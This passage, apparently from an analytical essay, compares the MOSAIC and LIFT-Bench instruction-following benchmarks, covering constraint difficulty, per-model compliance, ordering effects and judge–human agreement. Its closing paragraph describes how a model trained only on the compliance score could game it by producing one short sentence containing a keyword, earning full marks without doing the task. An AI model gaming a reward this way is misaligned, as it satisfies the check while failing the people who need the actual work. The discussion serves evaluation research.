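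MOSAIC has 4,000 prompts asking for marketing emails, product reviews, help pages and staff memos. Each has between 1 and 20 constraints from a fixed list of 21. Because the same constraints appear with different tasks and in different positions, Purpura and colleagues can measure how hard each one is, which ones conflict and whether order matters. DeepSeek-R1 8B followed the instruction to organise the text in dashed lists 7% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B followed it 99% of the time. Most models were worse at keeping the text easy to read when they also had to use given keywords. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models tended to follow constraints near the start of a prompt's list more reliably, whereas Claude, Gemini and Mixtral did better with later ones.

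LIFT-Bench's combined score alone can't distinguish these causes. A score of 0.775 might come from a good history in the wrong language or from one in German that fails a content requirement, though the individual verdicts would show which. MOSAIC's separation makes the cause easier to identify, but it leaves out most of what the email is supposed to contain. Goldstein and colleagues object that MOSAIC's constraints cover only format, style and structure, which is slightly unfair because one constraint requires correct product features and another requires the text to answer the reader's main question.

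Those broader constraints don't reveal much, however. All seven models scored at least 99% on both having a clear purpose and avoiding contradictions. GPT-4o-mini scored these constraints from 1 to 10, and a 5 was enough to pass, so some of the near-perfect results may reflect the low passing mark. On a sample of verdicts, the judge agreed with two human annotators 82% and 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 94% of the time.

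A separate compliance score is useful to a company choosing a model, as long as someone also tests the quality of the emails. The score would be risky as the only training reward. Many MOSAIC prompts have only a few constraints, and if those require only short sentences and a keyword, a single short sentence containing the keyword would earn full marks without promoting the product.
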